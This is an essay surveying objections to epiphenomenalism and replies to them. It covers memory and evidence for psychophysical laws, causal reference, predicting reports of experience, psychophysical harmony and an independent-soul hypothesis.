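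The account explains how reports can be accurate without sensations causing them. It works even for two people whose sensations of red and green are swapped, because each would learn to use "red" for whatever sensation tomatoes gave them. But a zombie child would learn the same words in the same way. The reports are guaranteed to be accurate only if a law connects the brain event with a sensation, and learning the words gives no evidence of that law.

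Michael Pauen, a German philosopher, argued in 2006 that epiphenomenalists can have no evidence for the laws they believe link brain events to experiences. They consider these laws separate from the laws of physics, so there could be a world with our physics but without these laws, and they need some reason to think that we do not live in it. Pauen grants for the sake of argument that each of us knows what we are feeling at this moment. But to establish a law, we have to compare many moments, and that requires memory.

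Suppose a woman wants to show that a certain brain state always comes with pain. She is in that state now and feels pain, and she remembers feeling pain in the same state yesterday. If epiphenomenalism is true, yesterday's brain state left a trace in her brain, but the pain did not. If that state had come with a tickle yesterday, or with no feeling at all, she would have the same memory today.

Chalmers's account of memory may be enough to say that we remember experiences, but it does not answer Pauen's question of how we know that the memories are right. Chalmers thinks we can remember last night's orange sunset because last night's brain state caused today's, and because our belief about the sunset was justified at the time. If critics insist that real memory requires the experience itself to have been a cause, he is content to say that we "pseudo-remember" experiences.

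Alexander Staudacher compared Pauen's challenge with the demand to prove that you are not a brain in a vat. Nobody can meet that demand, yet we know that there are tables and chairs, so perhaps epiphenomenalists do not have to rule out a world without the linking laws. Staudacher also thought that interactionists would face equally unanswerable doubts. Robinson adds a doubt for physicalists, that pain might really be a brain state combined with a certain phase of the Moon, while memories depend only on the brain state. No memory could disprove this, and physicalists rightly ignore it. Strøm-Hansen (2021) likewise defends Robinson against the complaints that he has no right to rely on laws linking brain and mind, and that on his view our true beliefs about experience are only lucky.

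These comparisons show that Pauen has not refuted epiphenomenalism. But his doubt differs from the one about the Moon, because epiphenomenalism itself implies that our memories would be the same whatever we had felt, whereas nothing in physicalism suggests that the Moon has anything to do with pain. A physicist doesn't have to prove that her thermometer works before using it, but she should worry if her own theory implies that it would show 20 degrees at any temperature.

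### Naming something that never affects you

According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), Daniel Dennett argued that if epiphenomenalism were correct, we could not even speak meaningfully about mental properties, let alone know about them. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky develops a similar argument in *Causal Reference* (2012).

Yudkowsky imagines a computer program that simulates balls bouncing off one another, with shadows that follow the balls but never affect them. He can know about the shadows because he is outside the program and sees them on a screen, but somebody made of the simulated balls could not. Then he supposes that our own universe is a program whose programmer has added two hidden variables, each with two possible values. Whenever Yudkowsky sneezes, one variable switches to its second value and the other switches to its first. Neither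 ever affects him. One day, without any evidence, he wonders whether there is a variable that records his sneezes by switching to 1. Nothing in his brain or his history settles which hidden variable this thought is about, or whether "1" means the first value or the second.

He contrasts this with the Sun. The Sun causes your sensations of brightness and warmth, and this causal link makes your word "Sun" refer to it and not to something else. He concludes that if experiences never affect the brain, then the brain produces nonsense when it makes someone say "I have experiences that did not cause these words."

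Chalmers argues that a word or phrase can refer to something with no causal connection to it. For example, "the largest star in the universe" picks out a particular star even if that star has never affected anyone. He is right, but we learned the word "star" from stars that did affect us. If pain has no physical effects, no brain has learned the word "pain" from pain. Chalmers therefore needs acquaintance, our direct awareness of our own experiences, to explain how "pain" refers. But on this view, acquaintance does not affect the brain processes that produce speech.

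Yudkowsky allows that we can refer to things that can no longer affect us. If a spaceship travels so far away that its light will never reach us, we can still talk about it, because we saw people build it and have learned from other cases that matter does not vanish. An epiphenomenalist might similarly say that "pain" means the feeling that a certain brain state produces by law. But people learned by observing matter that it persists. The brain that produces speech has never observed a feeling, so this definition of "pain" relies on the laws for which Pauen thinks there can be no evidence.

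Yetter-Chappell accepts that on her view no conscious thought causes any utterance, whether "the tea is ready" or "that hurts". She argues that communication still works. The speaker's brain produces both the thought that the tea is ready and the words, and the words act on the listener's brain, which produces a matching thought in the listener. Each person comes to understand what the other meant, and she thinks any further question about what the sounds mean is a matter of convention. This account is consistent, and it answers the claim that epiphenomenalists cannot discuss their own view. But it requires the brain's words to match the conscious thoughts, and that match itself needs explaining.

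### Predicting "I am experiencing the beautiful redness of red"

The same gap between words and experience appears in Bekkers and Ciaunica's *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), an idealist critique of physicalism. In their example, a future neuroscientist measures everything in a person's brain while the person looks at a rose. Using only the laws of physics, the scientist correctly predicts that a few moments later the person's vocal cords will produce the words "I am experiencing the beautiful redness of red." A physicalist may conclude that nothing remains to explain and that any non-physical redness is superfluous.

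Bekkers and Ciaunica do not dispute the prediction, but they think the physicalist makes a category error by mistaking a prediction of behaviour for an explanation of experience. A simple machine could say "I see red" whenever its sensor detected light of a certain wavelength. In their view, the scientist has only described a much more complicated version of that machine, without explaining why seeing red feels like anything.

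Their reply works against someone who thinks that predicting the report is the same as explaining the redness. It doesn't help the epiphenomenalist, because the simple machine would say "I see red" without seeing anything. If the person's words are produced in basically the same way, we need a reason to believe them. Bekkers and Ciaunica can give one because they are not dualists. On their view, the firing of the person's neurons is what the experience looks like from outside, so whatever the neurons cause, the experience causes. They accept Kim's argument that a mental state must be identical to a physical state to have any effects. A dualist who places the redness outside the physical world cannot give this reason.

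### Why do useful things feel good?

Some critics argue that consciousness must have effects because it evolved, and natural selection can favour a trait only if the trait affects behaviour. Epiphenomenalists reply that selection could have favoured certain brain processes for what they do, with experiences as a by-product. Similarly, selection favoured haemoglobin because it carries oxygen, and blood is red as a result, although the redness did nothing for survival.

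William James raised a version of this objection that is harder to answer. Beneficial activities such as eating, resting and warming up are mostly pleasant, while harmful ones such as burning, choking and starving are unpleasant. If feelings had no physical effects, this match would be unexplained luck. An animal could feel delight when its paw was in a fire and still pull the paw out, because its brain would move the paw regardless. It would survive as well as any other animal, so natural selection could not remove the mismatch.

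Robinson's reply distinguishes two sets of brain events. Sensory events produce feelings such as the taste of honey, while events in a reward system make an animal continue or repeat whatever led to them. Both affect behaviour, so natural selection could make the taste of honey and the reward occur together. Robinson says the word "pleasure" refers to whatever effect the reward events have in consciousness, so it is not luck that useful things bring pleasure.

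This explains why the taste of honey comes with the same feeling as other things we seek, but not why that feeling is nice. If reward events had produced agony, "pleasure" on Robinson's definition would have referred to agony, and animals would still have sought it.

Recent writers call the general puzzle psychophysical harmony. In *Psychophysical Harmony*, Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett assume dualism and causal closure and describe two kinds of match. In one, a state that makes us avoid something comes with a feeling that gives us a reason to avoid it. If the laws linking brains to feelings had swapped pain and pleasure, people would flee from delightful feelings and readily cause their children agony, while behaving exactly as they do now. Evolution cannot explain why the laws are not swapped, because it works within them and cannot change them.

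The other match is between experiences and what we say about them. To show that a common cause does not explain it, they describe two machines that print words and make sounds. The first makes a crunching noise just before it prints "HIGH" and a soft buzz just before it prints "LOUD". The second makes a high-pitched noise before "HIGH" and a loud noise before "LOUD". In each machine, an inner mechanism produces both the sound and the word. That is all we need to know about the first machine, but we would still want to know why the second machine's words are true of its sounds.

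The point about learned words solves part of the puzzle. People whose experiences of red and green were swapped would still speak truly, because "red" would mean something different for them. Cutter and Crummett agree, but point out that we also say red looks more like orange than like green. If the laws had given us the same buzzing sensation whatever our brains were doing, that statement would have been false, but we would still have made it.

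Cutter and Crummett conclude that harmony is evidence for God, who would have a reason to choose harmonious laws. For example, if theism starts out a tenth as probable as atheism, and harmony is 50 times as likely if theism is true as if atheism is, then theism becomes five times as probable as atheism. Adam Pautz, who also thinks harmony is a serious problem, objects that we might as well infer a cheese-loving God from the amount of cheese in the world. Cutter and Crummett reply that a perfectly good and powerful God is a much simpler hypothesis. The figure of 50 is the weak part of the argument, because nobody has a way to compare the probabilities of different sets of laws.

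Interactionism lets pain affect what we do, but that alone does not explain harmony better than epiphenomenalism does. If the laws had made pleasure cause withdrawal and pain cause approach, selection would have favoured animals that felt pleasure when they were burnt, and the mismatch would be just as complete. The interactionist needs a reason why pain could not have had the opposite effect. Mørch offers one in *Phenomenal Powers*, arguing that pain makes people try to avoid it because of how it feels, and that we cannot conceive of the same feeling, by its own nature, making them seek it. If she is right, harmony is no coincidence. An epiphenomenalist might accept that pain makes us try to avoid things, as long as the trying is also a mental event. But then the trying would not move the hand away from the stove, and it would be luck that the hand moved as we were trying to move it.

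Identity theorists have the shortest answer. If pain just is the brain state that makes us pull away, no further law connects the two. They still have to explain why a brain state feels like pain, and Cutter and Crummett think versions of the puzzle remain for physicalists too.

### A receiver with its own thoughts

So far, the mind that receives from the brain has had only feelings and perhaps thoughts that the brain produces. Suppose now that it is a separate soul with its own memory and reasoning. Yudkowsky describes something very close to this when he imagines a second little brain inside his own, made of shadow particles that affect one another and respond to the ordinary brain but never affect it.

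Unlike the epiphenomenalist's stream of experiences, the soul can have pains that cause its beliefs, because neither is physical and closure does not forbid one non-physical event from causing another. It can also store what it felt yesterday in its own memory and compare that with what it feels today, which would answer Pauen's objection. Yudkowsky agrees that his inner brain could work out its situation correctly. It could even imagine a universe in which everything else carried on without it.

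But a soul with no physical effects could not tell anyone about itself. Every book and conversation about souls would come from brains that had never received anything from a soul. So even if such a soul existed, the arguments people have given for souls would not be evidence of it. Kleiner and Hartmann's point about data also applies, since anything an experimenter could record is physical.

An independent soul also requires more coincidences than epiphenomenalism, because whole trains of thought have to match, not just feelings and words. Suppose the soul and the brain settle small questions separately, such as whether a door is locked or a joke is funny, and have a 99 percent chance of agreeing on each. The chance that they agree on 100 questions in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. For 500 questions it is less than 1 percent. Within a day or so, the person's mouth would say things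 the soul did not think, and the person's hands would try a door the soul remembered locking.

A soul that thought independently of the brain and only received from it would constantly notice that its body's words did not match its thoughts. You can check whether your words usually express what you think, and they do. You could therefore rule out for yourself that you have such a soul, although you could not pass on the result.

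If the brain instead determines everything the soul thinks and remembers, the match is no coincidence, but the soul loses its advantage over a stream of experiences. Its memory of yesterday's pain is now whatever the brain supplies today, so Pauen's doubt applies again, and the brain would have given it the belief that it is a soul in any case. On Yetter-Chappell's view, memory works this way. She holds that what we felt yesterday cannot be stored anywhere, so the brain records its own earlier state and uses that record to produce a new experience resembling the old one.
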